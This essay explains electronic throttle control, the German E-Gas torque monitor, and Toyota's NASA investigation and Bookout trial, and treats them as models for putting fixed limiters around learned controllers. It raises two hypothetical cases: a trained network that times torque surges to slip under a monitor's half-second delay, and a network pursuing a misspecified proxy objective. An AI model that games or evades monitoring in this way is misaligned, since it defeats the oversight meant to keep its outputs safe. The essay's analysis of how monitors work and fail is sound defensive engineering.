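# Electronic throttle control as a model for limiting learned controllers

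## What the electronic throttle separates, and the question it raises for learned controllers

In electronic throttle control, sensors measure the position of a car's accelerator pedal and a computer uses a motor to move the throttle valve. No cable connects the pedal to the valve. The valve is a pivoting plate in the engine's air intake, and it is the main control on a petrol engine's power because the engine can burn more fuel only if it takes in more air. Carmakers introduced the system in the late 1990s, according to *The Electronics-Intensive Automobile*, a chapter of a 2012 National Academies study of safety in car electronics.

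A computer between the accelerator pedal and the throttle valve can open the valve more or less than the driver asked. It can also run a simpler program that checks the main one and cuts the engine's power when something goes wrong. That simpler program makes throttles relevant to machine learning. Many controllers are now trained, without an engineer writing down their rules, and one way to limit them would be to place a fixed, non-learned check between them and whatever they operate. Cars have used a version of this arrangement for more than twenty years, with an ordinary program as the controller.

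### The cable and what replaced it

In older cars the driver's foot moved the throttle valve directly. *Throttle-valve housings* (2010), from the parts maker Hella, explains that pressing the pedal pulled on rods or a Bowden cable (a wire sliding inside a sheath, as on a bicycle brake), which turned the valve. Springs closed it when the driver let go. The throttle could stay open if a link disconnected, a spring broke, or cold stiffened the moving parts. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes such faults in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), a proposed rule it later withdrew. The existing US standard, from the 1970s, requires the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal or when any single part of the linkage disconnects.

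Engineers at first added electronics but kept the cable. *New Approaches to Electronic Throttle Control* (1991), a conference paper, describes a device that changed the effective length of the cable between pedal and valve to provide traction control, which stops driven wheels from spinning. The device needed no pedal sensor because the mechanical link remained.

The full electronic throttle removes that link. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* lists its typical parts: two sensors on the pedal, a control unit, an electric motor that turns the valve, and two sensors on the valve. The control unit here is the engine control unit (ECU), the computer that turns pedal position and other signals into throttle, fuel and ignition commands. The brakes and throttle control remained independent of each other after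 the change, according to a later chapter.

### One press of the pedal

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) is the most detailed public account of such a system. NASA engineers examined Toyota's throttle at the regulator's request. The report focuses on the 2005 Camry, and the numbers below come from it.

When the driver presses the pedal, the voltages from its two sensors rise at the same rate, one starting at about 0.8 volts and the other at about 1.6. The ECU uses the lower signal for control and the higher one to check it. If the two signals are inconsistent, the ECU records a fault and restricts the throttle. If one pedal sensor fails, the valve can open to about 18 degrees of its 84-degree range, which is enough to drive home slowly.

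If the readings agree, the ECU calculates the driver's command by subtracting the stored voltage of a released pedal from the current voltage. At 3.0 volts, or 2.2 above rest, the ECU commands a fully open valve, and pressing further has no effect. The ECU converts the driver's command into a valve angle, takes the larger of that angle and any angle requested by cruise control, and combines the result with what is needed to keep the engine idling.

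The result is only a target. To reach it, the ECU subtracts the measured valve angle from the commanded one to get an error, *e*, and sets the motor's drive by a standard rule:

drive = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (sum of recent errors) + K₃ × (rate at which *e* is changing)

The three constants set how strongly the motor reacts to each term. Current flows in about 500 pulses a second, and the motor turns the valve through reduction gears against two return springs. The valve sensors measure the new angle, and the calculation runs again. If the valve sticks, the middle term keeps growing and the motor pushes harder, until the current reaches its limit and the ECU records a fault. Otherwise the valve opens, more air flows in, the ECU adds fuel to match, and the car speeds up.

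### Why the engine may give less or more than the foot asks

A cable ties the valve's position to the pedal's, whereas an ECU treats the pedal's signal as one of several requests. *Drive By Wire*, by the motoring journalist Edgar (2000), explains how this works in an early German system, Bosch's ME-Motronic. The ECU gathers requests for torque (the engine's turning force) from the driver, cruise control, stability control and its own idle program, ranks them, and only then works out a valve angle. It also smooths the driver's request to prevent jerks, and Edgar notes that "the driver may not get what he requested".

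Toyota's engineers gave each source of commands its own limit. NASA recorded these for the 2005 Camry:

| Source of the command | What it may do to the throttle |
|---|---|
| Accelerator pedal | Anything from 0 to 84 degrees |
| Idle speed control | Open by at most 15 degrees; typically 3 |
| Cruise control | Open as far as the set speed requires, up to an acceleration of 0.06 g |
| Gear shifting | Open by at most 5 degrees, counted within idle control |
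| Stability and traction control | Close only |

Only the pedal can open the valve fully and keep it there. The automatic functions get roughly the range that their jobs need.

Speed limiting is a newer reason for a car to deliver less power than the driver requests. A regulation summarised by the Council of the EU (2021) requires "intelligent speed assistance" on new vehicle types from July 2022 and on all new vehicles from July 2024. Carmakers may choose among several designs. The European Transport Safety Council's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* gives its highest effectiveness rating to a design that cuts engine power at the legal limit but lets the driver override it by pressing the pedal further. Some American drivers will have less choice. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that several states passed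 laws in 2025 requiring speed limiters for repeat offenders, and *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers* (Miletich) describes an Illinois law of June 2026 that applies after two offences in a year.

### Commanding, interpreting, checking

The everyday phrase "speed limiter" obscures the distinction between three roles. A person gives a command by pressing the pedal. A controller interprets the command and produces an output for an actuator, which carries it out. The actuator may be a valve motor, a brake, a steering motor or even a software tool. A limiter is a non-learned component that checks the controller's output and can block, reduce or replace it before it reaches the actuator. One electronic unit may contain both the controller and the limiter.

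A limiter here is meant to restrain the controller, unlike a court-ordered speed limiter, which is meant to restrain the driver. Some designs also overrule the driver, as when pressing the brake cancels the accelerator.

In the Camry, for example, if either pedal sensor shows a released pedal, the ECU cuts fuel to keep the engine from exceeding 2,500 revolutions per minute, whatever the position of the throttle valve. This check uses only the pedal signal and the engine speed. It does not repeat the throttle calculation or determine why the valve is open.

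The permitted set is the range of outputs the limiter allows at a given moment. Here, with the pedal released, it is every engine speed up to 2,500. The fallback is the action that follows when the limiter rejects an output, in this case the fuel cut. German engine controllers use a more elaborate check that calculates the torque the driver's request can justify.

Confusion between commanding and interpreting causes practical problems even when nothing has failed. NASA found complaints from owners whose cars had seemed to accelerate by themselves on hills. The gearbox had changed down so that cruise control could hold the set speed. The owners had handed over more authority than they realised. A limiter would not have intervened, because the controller was working correctly.

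### When training replaces the written program

An ordinary ECU runs a written program, so engineers can read its rules, though the code may be long and hard to follow. NASA's team searched more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code for a path that would open the throttle without input from the driver, and identified none. An engineer can also look up the setting for how strongly the software smooths a sudden press of the pedal.

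NASA calls some of the ECU's routines learning algorithms, a term that can be misleading. These routines adjust single stored numbers, such as the pedal sensor's voltage when the pedal is released, to allow for wear and temperature. Engineers wrote the adjustment rule and limited its effect, so a false value for the released pedal can add at most 10 degrees to the commanded throttle opening.

A learned policy is a controller whose behaviour comes from training a neural network rather than from rules written by an engineer. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs score well on examples or trials. Anyone with access can print the weights, but generally can't read from them what the network will do when the driver presses the accelerator hard at a junction. Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try.

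The controller's purpose is as hard to read as its rules. Suppose engineers train a network to turn pedal presses into valve angles, and score each practice drive by how little an accelerometer under the seat moves. Their specification calls for a smooth response to the driver, but training rewards keeping the accelerometer still. On most roads, both lead to the same behaviour. But when a driver pulls out across fast traffic and presses the pedal to the floor, the network opens the valve slowly, because doing so scored well in training. Keeping the accelerometer still is an opaque objective, meaning an aim that a controller in effect pursues but that nobody can read from its specification or its code. The term does not imply malice or an inner life.

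A limiter is attractive because it does not have to close that gap. The Camry's fuel cut would work just as well if a neural network were moving the valve, since the cut depends only on engine speed and pedal position. But in the junction example, a limiter that only caps the valve's opening would not prevent the network's hesitation, because a valve that is open too little is still well below the cap. To prevent the hesitation, the limiter would also need a minimum opening. It would then be doing part of the controller's job, because someone would have to work out how much power a given press of the pedal should produce at a given moment.

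In Toyota's table of limits, gear shifting is easy to hold to 5 degrees of throttle opening because smoothing a gear change needs no more. A learned policy that interprets the pedal needs the whole range, so a cap on opening restrains it very little. The remaining protection has to come from limits that depend on the situation, such as the 2,500 limit, which applies only when the pedal is released.

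### Five questions for every case

Whether the throttle's arrangement can hold a learned controller depends on features of the particular machine. Five questions bring them out.

1. Is the command measurable? The pedal turns a driver's wish into two voltages, so "foot off the pedal" is something a simple circuit can detect. A passenger who tells a car to hurry but be careful has also given a command, and no sensor reads it off.

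2. Can the limiter compute the permitted set without trusting the controller? A constant such as 0.06 g needs nobody's cooperation. A speed limit is harder. Draft rules from the Council of the EU define the speed control function in terms of a "perceived speed limit", which is the limit as the car's own system determines it. If the controller under check also supplied that perception, it would be setting its own bounds.

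3. Does the limiter have independent measurement, that is, information it obtains without relying on the controller it checks? Duplicate sensors do not settle this. The Camry's two valve sensors share a power supply, and when NASA's engineers added 30 to 40 ohms of resistance to that supply line, the valve opened about 3 degrees further and the ECU recorded no fault. Both signals had dropped together, so comparing them revealed nothing.

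4. Is there a safe fallback? An unpowered throttle motor lets the springs move the valve to 6.5 degrees, slightly more open than idle. NHTSA counts a default of this kind as a safety benefit, because the engine keeps running and the driver can get out of traffic. So even for a car engine, switching off is not always the safest response. Other machines may have no state that is safe to enter at every moment, or may need time to reach one.

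5. Is there a bypass, meaning any route from the controller to the world that does not pass through the limiter? NHTSA mentions an engine that regulates its air with the intake valves for part of its range while the throttle plate stays open. A limiter that watched only the plate would have no hold on that engine's power. The regulator drew the sensible conclusion that its standard should concern the force driving the car, whatever the position of the plate. For a learned controller, answering the question means listing every output it can produce, including those its designers never thought of as controls.

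## The three-level torque monitor in German engine controllers

The Camry's fuel cut applies only when the driver's foot is off the pedal, but German carmakers use a check that covers the pedal's whole range. While the engine runs, a small program calculates the most torque that the pedal's position could justify, estimates the engine's actual torque, and intervenes if the estimate stays above the limit. Engineers call this the E-Gas ("electronic gas pedal") monitoring concept.

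Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen formed a working group and found that their petrol and diesel engine controllers already monitored themselves in much the same way. They agreed on a common version that carmakers and suppliers could use without legal or patent worries, according to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's blog guide to the resulting standard. The VDA, the German car industry's association, publishes the standard. Carbonaro, Dallara and colleagues (2015) cite version 5.0 in *Asil B-compliant implementation of automotive safety-related functions*, a patent application from the Italian parts maker Magneti Marelli. They add that functions governing engine torque must meet level B on the car industry's safety scale, which runs from A to D (the strictest).

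The standard contains seventeen guidelines, which put protecting life first. Monitoring functions should be simple and depend as little as possible on how the driver reacts. The car must remain controllable after a single fault, even if that fault combines with an earlier, undetected one.

Patents, mostly from the supplier Bosch, describe the mechanism in more detail. A patent records what a company claimed as an invention, so the numbers in any particular car may differ.

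### Level 1: producing the torque

Level 1 is the program that runs the engine. *A New Approach to Functional and Software Structure for Engine Management Systems* (Gerhardt, Hönninger and Bischof, 1998) describes Bosch's version, the ME7. It ranks torque requests, some of which come from within the engine program, for example to heat the catalytic converter or protect engine parts. Carmakers can choose comfortable or sporty smoothing, and the program converts the result into a throttle angle, an ignition timing and an amount of fuel.

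Level 1 calculates a long-term torque for the throttle and a short-term one for spark and fuel, because the engine responds to them at different speeds. At low engine speed, a change in throttle angle can take several hundred milliseconds to reach the cylinders, because the intake pipe has to fill or empty first. Changes in spark and fuel take effect at the next combustion.

At the centre of the program is a model of how much torque combustion produces:

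torque = T(air, speed) × mixture factor × spark factor × fuel-cut factor

T is the torque that a given air charge produces at a given engine speed when the spark timing is ideal and the mixture is chemically balanced. The other factors reduce it when the mixture is off balance, the spark timing is not ideal, or some cylinders receive no fuel. Gerhardt and colleagues compared the spark factor with measurements at 1,000 operating points of a four-cylinder engine and found that a single curve could represent it. Level 1 also uses the formula in reverse to calculate the air charge from the required torque.

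### Level 2: permitted torque and actual torque

The patent application *Method for controlling a vehicle drive unit* (Doerr, Niemann and colleagues, 2009) describes how level 2 checks the result. Level 2 reads the pedal position and engine speed and calculates its own value for the driver's request, because level 1 may have misread the signals. From this it calculates a permitted torque. It then estimates the actual torque, using the measured air flow, the mixture and the ignition timing for a petrol engine, or the fuel pressure and the times at which the injectors open and close for a diesel.

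The comparison itself is one line:

fault if actual torque > permitted torque, for longer than a set delay

Like any cap, it lets through an engine that produces too little torque.

In *Method and device for controlling a drive unit of a vehicle*, another Bosch patent, the permitted torque comes from a stored table indexed by pedal position and engine speed. Each entry is the largest torque that the pedal position could call for at that speed, plus an allowance for functions such as idle control. The permitted value rises at once when the driver presses harder but falls gradually when the driver lifts off, because air already in the intake pipe keeps producing torque for a moment. An earlier German application, summarised by Doerr and colleagues, also raises the limit while the engine is cold or heavy electrical loads are running.

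All these allowances put the permitted torque above what the driver requested. In *Method and device for monitoring a control unit*, level 2 recalculates the request independently and adds an explicit offset that varies with the engine's operating range. The offset prevents false alarms, but level 2 can't detect excess torque smaller than the offset.

Bosch's table-based patent reduces this drawback by using two limits. The lower limit normally caps the torque that Level 1 requests. If ordinary requests add up to more than this, the program trims them and the car keeps driving. The upper limit applies to the estimated actual torque. Because the trimming already handles harmless excesses, engineers can set the upper limit closer to normal operation and still treat a breach as a real fault.

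### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. While cruising gently, a driver presses the pedal slightly, which level 1 should convert into a request for 40 newton-metres (Nm) of torque. Level 2 uses the same pedal position and engine speed to look up a permitted torque of 70 Nm.

A software fault in level 1 now opens the throttle much too far. With that much air, the engine could produce 150 Nm at ideal ignition timing. The mixture is balanced (a factor of 1), the spark is coming later than ideal (0.8), and every cylinder is receiving fuel (1). Level 2 therefore estimates the torque at 150 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 120 Nm.

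| Time since the fault | Driver's request | Permitted torque | Estimated torque | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 40 Nm | 70 Nm | 40 Nm | Fault counter at zero |
| 10 ms | 40 Nm | 70 Nm | 120 Nm | Counter starts to rise |
| 250 ms | 40 Nm | 70 Nm | 120 Nm | Counter half full: assumed defect |
| 500 ms | 40 Nm | 70 Nm | 120 Nm | Counter full: confirmed defect, fuel cut |

The terms "assumed defect" and "confirmed defect" come from the standard, which requires a defined reaction to each. A delay is necessary because a single bad reading should not stop a car in traffic. The Porsche patent *Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers* (Gruenter, 2011) puts the usual delay at about half a second. At 50 km/h the car travels about 7 metres in that time.

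Cutting the fuel is one of several possible reactions. Gruenter notes that production controllers restrict the air supply instead. Doerr and colleagues list a lower torque target, a cap on engine speed and, in the extreme case, switching a motor off. The standard requires reactions in stages and permits stopping the engine only when nothing else would keep the car controllable. It also requires smooth transitions when a reaction ends, so that full power does not return with a jolt.

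### How another function can hide a fault

Porsche found a weakness in this delay during trials. If the driver lifts off the accelerator on a slippery road while a faulty level 1 keeps the throttle open, the wheels spin. Traction control then delays the spark, and the torque drops below the permitted value. When the wheels grip again, traction control stops delaying the spark and the torque surges. If the fault counter returns to zero at every drop, it may never reach its limit. Gruenter reports that detecting the fault took more than a minute in extreme cases when traction control or the engine-speed limiter was active.

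The remedy was to subtract a fixed amount from the counter at each drop instead of resetting it. Detection then took 700 to 800 milliseconds with traction control working, compared with about 500 without it.

This matters more for a learned controller than for a conventional one, because training could tie the controller's behaviour to the length of the delay. A broken sensor or a programming error has no such connection. If engineers train a network with the monitor running, penalise it whenever the monitor trips, and reward quick acceleration, the network may learn to produce surges that end just before the half-second delay ends. Gruenter's counter would catch a series of such surges only if each one added more to the count than the following pause took away.

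### Level 3: checking the processor

Levels 1 and 2 usually run on the same processor, so a defect in that chip could corrupt the torque calculation and its check together. Bosch had earlier used a second computer for monitoring. Bederna and Zeller, in *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a vehicle*, moved both tasks onto one computer to save parts and money. They kept the pedal signals for the two levels on separate input paths and added a small separate chip, a watchdog, to test whether the computer was still working. (Toyota's ECU had a monitor chip too.)

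The test is an exchange of questions and answers:

1. The watchdog picks a question at random and sends it as a pulse of a particular width.
2. The width determines which of the monitoring subprograms the processor has to run.
3. On entering each subprogram the processor adds one number to a first counter, and on leaving it adds a different number to a second.
4. The processor sends back both totals as pulses, and the watchdog compares them with the expected answer.

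If the watchdog receives a wrong answer, it can reset the processor, switch off the circuit that drives the throttle motor, or limit the engine's power. Bederna and Zeller found that two different questions were enough.

Correct totals show that the subprograms ran from beginning to end, but not that they calculated the torque correctly. *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit* describes a later Bosch design that also tests whether level 2 detects excessive torque. About every 200 milliseconds, in suitable conditions such as a released pedal, the separate chip makes level 2 calculate with test values that amount to far too much torque. The fault counter should rise and a fault signal should reach the chip, which then ends the test. If no signal arrives, level 2 may still be working correctly, because cruise control raises the permitted torque. The chip therefore continues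 the test while level 2 calculates as if cruise control were off. If there is still no signal, the chip shuts down the outputs for air, fuel and ignition or restricts the engine to emergency power.

The monitor also depends on a working shut-off circuit. An engine may run for years without a torque fault, and the circuit could fail unnoticed in that time. The standard therefore requires the engine controller to test its redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, which lasts from engine start to the next engine stop. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's account of applying the design to other equipment, places this test at power-up. Another guideline requires the shut-off paths to keep working if the supply voltage drifts.

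### Why a short program can check a long one

Level 2 can be short because its task is easier. Level 1 must find a torque that suits the driver, the gearbox, the emissions rules and the idling engine at once, while Level 2 only checks whether the torque is more than the pedal position could account for. Level 2 doesn't have to work out the best ignition timing or how sporty the car should feel. An engineer can read its table entry by entry and confirm, for instance, that a released pedal never permits strong acceleration.

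Level 1 also can't press the pedal, so no fault in level 1 can raise the limit. Like the Camry's fuel cut, level 2 would therefore work unchanged if level 1 used a neural network to interpret the pedal.

Carbonaro and colleagues offer a precedent for having a more trustworthy part supervise a less trustworthy one. In their design, a cheap chip developed without a safety rating carries out a safety function and runs its own diagnosis. A microcontroller developed to level B repeats selected tests, compares the results, and cuts power to the equipment if they disagree. The engineers know the correct result of each test in advance, but nobody knows in advance the correct output of a learned driving policy at a busy junction. The cheap chip also powers the microcontroller, so a voltage surge could disable both. The inventors guard against this with separate voltage monitors in the circuits that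 drive some of the equipment.

Keeping level 2 simple also takes work. Doerr and colleagues state that every level 1 function that affects torque needs a counterpart in level 2. If engineers add an automatic start-stop system, level 2 needs rules for when a starter motor may turn the engine. Each addition makes level 2 more like the level 1 program it is supposed to check.

### Hybrid and electric drives

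An electric motor with too much current can push a car forward just as an open throttle can, so engineers extended the torque comparison to hybrids. Doerr and colleagues compare the sum of the permitted engine and motor torques with the sum of the actual torques. They estimate the motor's torque from its current, voltage and speed.

A motor can also brake the car by acting as a generator, which makes its torque negative. The application allows designers to include negative torque in the total or to treat it as zero. Suppose the permitted total is 70 Nm, the engine is producing 90 Nm and the motor is braking with 30 Nm. Including the negative torque gives a total of 60 Nm, which passes, while treating it as zero gives 90 Nm, which the monitor detects as a fault.

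Niemann and Juenemann (2011), in *Monitoring system for a hybrid drive*, subtract the motor's actual torque from the permitted total and treat the remainder as the engine's limit, so that Bosch could keep its existing engine software. With 150 Nm permitted in total and 60 Nm coming from the motor, the engine may produce 90 Nm. They did this because Level 2 saved memory by storing torques as percentages of the engine's maximum, which shrank the code to between a quarter and a half of its size. That format could not store values above 100%, and a hybrid's total torque could exceed that.

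Their version also changes the source of the actual torque value used in the comparison. The motor has its own control unit, which monitors itself and reports its target torque along with a status signal. Unless the status signal indicates a malfunction, the engine controller takes the target as the actual torque. The engine controller has no independent measurement of this torque, so it relies on the report from the unit that produces it.

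The three-level design has since spread to electric vehicles. *Functional Safety for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles*, a conference paper, presents a torque-monitoring concept for an electric car, and *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013) cites E-Gas among the industry's efforts to harmonise safety. The chip maker Texas Instruments shows how one of its microcontrollers could run level 1 on one processing unit and level 2 on another, with a separate device for level 3.

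*EGAS Architecture Concept* applies the three levels outside the engine, to a converter that charges a car's low-voltage battery from its high-voltage one. Because the danger is heat, the converter reduces its output at a warning temperature and shuts down at a higher one. The paper judges the design good for functions up to level B, but points out that automated driving increasingly needs systems that keep working after a fault. Shutting off is a reasonable last resort for an engine because the driver can still steer and brake.

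### When the torque request does not come from the pedal

When cruise control is on, the engine may produce high torque on a hill while the driver's foot is off the pedal. A monitor whose torque limit depended only on the pedal would flag this as a fault. Bosch's patents describe several ways to avoid this.

Bederna and Zeller's design suspends or modifies the comparison while cruise control is active. Level 2 instead checks whether cruise control should be on, using the brake signal, the off-switch and a minimum speed. The two later Bosch designs, the one with the test values and the one with the table, switch to a preset maximum as the permitted torque. An earlier application, summarised by Doerr and colleagues, raises the permitted torque to match the outside request whenever that request is larger than the pedal position would allow.

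Basing the torque limit on the request gives the tightest check on the engine. If cruise control requests 110 Nm and the margin is 30 Nm, the limit is 140 Nm, and a level 1 fault that produces 200 Nm will trip the monitor. But if cruise control has miscalculated and the car needs only 20 Nm, the limit is still 140 Nm, so the monitor allows the excess torque.

Guideline 12 of the standard makes the sender of a message responsible for its content, so a control unit that requests torque must secure its own request. The engine controller must check the transmission path and whether the message is up to date. Mueller and Kaiser describe a patented way to do this, in which levels 1 and 2 protect the data separately so that either can detect a transmission error.

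The rule makes sense for a car assembled from many suppliers' parts. The maker of an engine controller can't know why a gearbox or a radar unit needs more torque, and could not recalculate every request without rebuilding the other unit's software. The drawback is that the engine controller verifies only that the request arrived as sent, so the sender is responsible for making sure the request is sensible.

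Suppose a learned driving policy requests 120 Nm while the car is approaching a stationary queue. The message is intact and current, level 2 sets the permitted torque at 150 Nm, and the engine delivers 120 Nm, so no counter changes. In the worked example, the same 120 Nm led to a fuel cut because the driver's pedal position set the limit at 70 Nm. Here the monitor has no human command to compare with the torque, so it confirms only that the engine is delivering what the policy requested.

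The driver can still press the brake or the off-switch, and level 2 can read both without relying on the policy. But this protection starts only when the driver notices the danger, and the guidelines say monitoring should depend as little as possible on the driver's reaction. Toyota's 0.06 g cap on cruise control's acceleration would limit a learned policy just as well and give the driver more time, but the car could still roll gently into the queue.

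Under guideline 12, any better check has to be part of the sender. For ordinary cruise control, engineers could write a check like level 2, because the driver sets a speed and the car measures its own. No request for more torque is justified above the set speed. Keeping a distance from the car ahead requires one more measurement, for example from a radar. A learned policy that drives through a town responds to pedestrians, signals and other drivers' intentions, and a table of two measured numbers can't give the torque permissible in a street scene. The sender's check would need to perceive the road independently of the policy and use a rule simple enough for an engineer to inspect.

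## Toyota's throttle: the NASA investigation and the Bookout trial

The Camry's fuel cut follows a rule separate from the throttle calculation. But a check with an independent rule can still share a chip, memory and input signals with the program it checks, so one fault could stop both. Engineers argued over whether Toyota's design had this weakness, first in a federal investigation and then before an Oklahoma jury. They left an unusually full public record of how a throttle's protections work together, but a dispute about one fatal crash remains unresolved.

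### Complaints and recalls

Between 2003 and 2006 NHTSA opened four inquiries after Toyota and Lexus owners petitioned it about cars that had sped up by themselves. According to the National Academies review, the agency decided in each case that the driver had probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, an error known as pedal misapplication. In 2007 NHTSA analysts noticed a different pattern, in which cars already travelling fast kept accelerating for a long time. They found that loose rubber floor mats could trap the pedal. Two years later a trapped pedal caused a crash near San Diego that killed four people. Toyota recalled cars to reshape the pedal, and in January 2010 it recalled others whose pedals were slow to spring back.

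Many owners suspected the electronics, and members of Congress asked NHTSA to investigate. In March 2010 the agency brought in NASA engineers.

From 2000 to 2010, owners sent NHTSA 426,911 complaints of all kinds about all makes. NASA counted 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration among them, of which 3,054 concerned Toyotas, including 831 about the Camry. That is a large share for one company, but the number of complaints depends on publicity as well as faults, and reports rose after news coverage. When Toyota's models changed to electronic throttles, reports rose slightly for some models, did not change for others and fell slightly for the rest. Reports of unintended acceleration are also rare, at roughly one a year for every 100,000 vehicles.

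More than half of the events NASA reviewed involved a large throttle opening with no known cause. Many drivers also said the brakes had not held the car, but mechanics typically found nothing wrong afterwards.

### How NASA looked for a fault

NASA's team assumed the electronics had a flaw and used the drivers' accounts to work out where it might be. Toyota gave the team its circuit drawings, its source code and access to its engineers. NHTSA supplied six cars bought from owners who had complained, covering three generations of the throttle system.

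The engineers built bench simulators from a pedal, an ECU and a throttle, and introduced broken wires, short circuits and wrong resistances. They exposed the cars to radio interference well above the levels that certification requires. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. Other members of the team ran automated analysis tools on the code and built working models of its throttle functions. The team did not assess Toyota's development process or study timing faults. They never found a Toyota that would repeat a large unintended throttle opening, so they had no failing car to take apart.

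NASA identified five failsafe modes, from restricted pedal control to complete engine shutdown. The 18-degree throttle limit after a pedal sensor fails and the fuel cut at 2,500 revolutions per minute were the two that protected the whole system.

The driver could also brake, shift to neutral or switch off the ignition, and NASA found no electrical way for the throttle system to disable the brakes. But braking gets harder with the throttle wide open. The brakes' power assistance draws on a reservoir of vacuum, which a driver can use up by pumping the pedal with the throttle open 35 degrees or more.

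### Two failures that could escape detection

NASA described two hypothetical failures that could open the throttle without leaving a fault code.

One was a double fault in the pedal, in which two stray electrical paths would have to form in the right places and in the right order, each with a resistance in a narrow range. The two sensor signals would then be wrong, but they would be consistent with each other, as they are when a driver presses the pedal. No failsafe would respond, because the ECU would read them as a valid command.

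The team had found one of the two faults in a pedal from a complainant's car. The pedal contained tin whiskers, thin crystals that can grow from tin-plated surfaces and that conduct electricity. One whisker had connected the outputs of the two sensors, while a second, about as long, had not touched anything. In tests with this pedal, the short circuit could defeat the 18-degree limit after the driver had switched the ignition off and on again. NASA judged that another specific fault could in theory then cause unintended acceleration. But such short circuits should have produced fault codes at least the first time the car started, and Toyota's warranty records showed no such pattern. Measurements on the six cars found no sign of the necessary electrical paths.

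The other hypothetical failure was in software. The main processor would have to open the throttle by more than 5 degrees with the pedal released, keep managing fuel and ignition correctly, and go undetected by the monitor. NASA searched Toyota's code and found no way for it to produce such a fault.

### What NASA concluded and what the Secretary announced

NASA could not prove that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings. It added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", but that its tests had not shown the electronics to be a likely cause. Its engineers wrote that cars are now so complex that no reasonable amount of testing can prove their software free of errors, so the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

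The government announced the results in February 2011. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said in the press release, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019). Michael Kirsch, who helped lead NASA's team, was more careful in the same release, saying that NASA had "found no evidence" of such a cause. According to the release, the only known causes of dangerous unintended acceleration were sticking pedals and floor mats. By then, Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles for those two defects.

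NASA had not found an electronic cause, but LaHood said that there was none. The difference mattered two years later, when plaintiffs' experts argued that NASA had lacked information it needed.

### The crash and the verdict

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry, with her friend Barbara Schwarz as passenger. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), whose account favours the plaintiffs, reports that the car would not slow down and that Bookout pulled the parking brake. The right rear tyre made a 150-foot skid mark and the left rear tyre a 25-foot one. The car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Schwarz died, and Bookout took five months to recover.

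Toyota's lawyer suggested that the driver, Bookout, had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle system and called two software experts, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and the consultant Michael Barr. Koopman (2014) notes in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that he never saw the source code, but Barr's team had studied it for about 18 months in a guarded room.

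In October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and the same to Schwarz's estate. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jury to award punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum within hours, before the jury had set them. By 2014 this was still the only case about the throttle's software to have reached trial, and Toyota was settling hundreds of others. The company continued to deny that the system was flawed. Its $1.2 billion criminal penalty in March 2014 was for misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals, not software.

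### Two chips in one region

Koopman's testimony relied on two ideas from safety engineering. One was the single point of failure, a part whose failure alone is enough to make the whole system unsafe. He gave the example of an aircraft on which one engine's computer could switch off both fuel pumps.

A fault containment region is a part of a system surrounded by a barrier that keeps inside faults from spreading out and outside faults from getting in. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman compares the barrier to a moat. Engineers assume that a fault may do anything within its region, so a check in the same region may fail together with the thing it checks, however well it is designed.

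Koopman told the jury that the main processor and monitor chip in the Camry's ECU formed a single region. The pedal had two sensors, but both signals entered through one input block on the monitor chip, which turned the voltages into numbers and passed them to the main processor. If the block produced two wrong numbers that matched, comparing them would not reveal the error. The input block was therefore a single point of failure. The valve sensors' shared power supply had the same drawback.

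Koopman's alternative was to send one pedal signal to each chip. Each chip would convert its own signal and compare the result with the other's. They would keep running if the readings were close, such as 15 and 16 degrees, but reset or shut down if they were far apart, such as 16 and 30.

NASA analysed only the main processor's software and did not examine the monitor chip's internal behaviour. Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* quotes a Toyota engineer's testimony that the company never received the monitor's source code, which the supplier Denso had written, and did not review its design. Nobody had independently reviewed the program that was supposed to catch the main processor's errors until Barr's team read it.

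NASA also had wrong information about the memory. Radiation can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, and some memory chips carry extra bits with which they detect and correct such errors. NASA credited the 2005 Camry with this protection. Barr testified that the car did not have it and that Toyota had told NASA in an email that it did. He found two further gaps:

- NASA believed that the software kept a second copy of every critical value. It kept none of the target throttle angle.
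- Toyota had told NASA that the program used 41% of its stack, a block of temporary working memory. Barr put the figure at 94%, before counting functions that call themselves and can use much more. An overflow would have overwritten data belonging to the operating system.

How often might such faults occur? Koopman made a rough estimate from published failure rates. He took one hardware fault per 100,000 hours for each chip and assumed that 2% were dangerous, which gives 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. About 430,000 Camrys were built each year, and he assumed that each ran for an hour a day:

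430,000 cars × 365 hours ≈ 157 million hours a year

157 × 0.2 ≈ 31 dangerous faults a year

The estimate covers many kinds of "dangerous" failure, including some that the failsafes would catch, so it is not a count of runaway cars. But it shows why test driving could not settle the matter. Toyota had driven 35 million miles in system tests and run individual software modules for 11 million hours. Koopman calculated that this came to an hour or two of testing for each vehicle sold, while owners drive each vehicle for thousands of hours.

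### Failsafes that stopped with the throttle program

The main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks, which took turns. One of them, called Task X at the trial because the court kept its real name secret, calculated the throttle angle. According to Barr, Task X also ran all five of the failsafe modes that NASA had counted, including the fuel cut. The operating system kept a list with one bit for each task, and a single flipped bit could stop a task from running.

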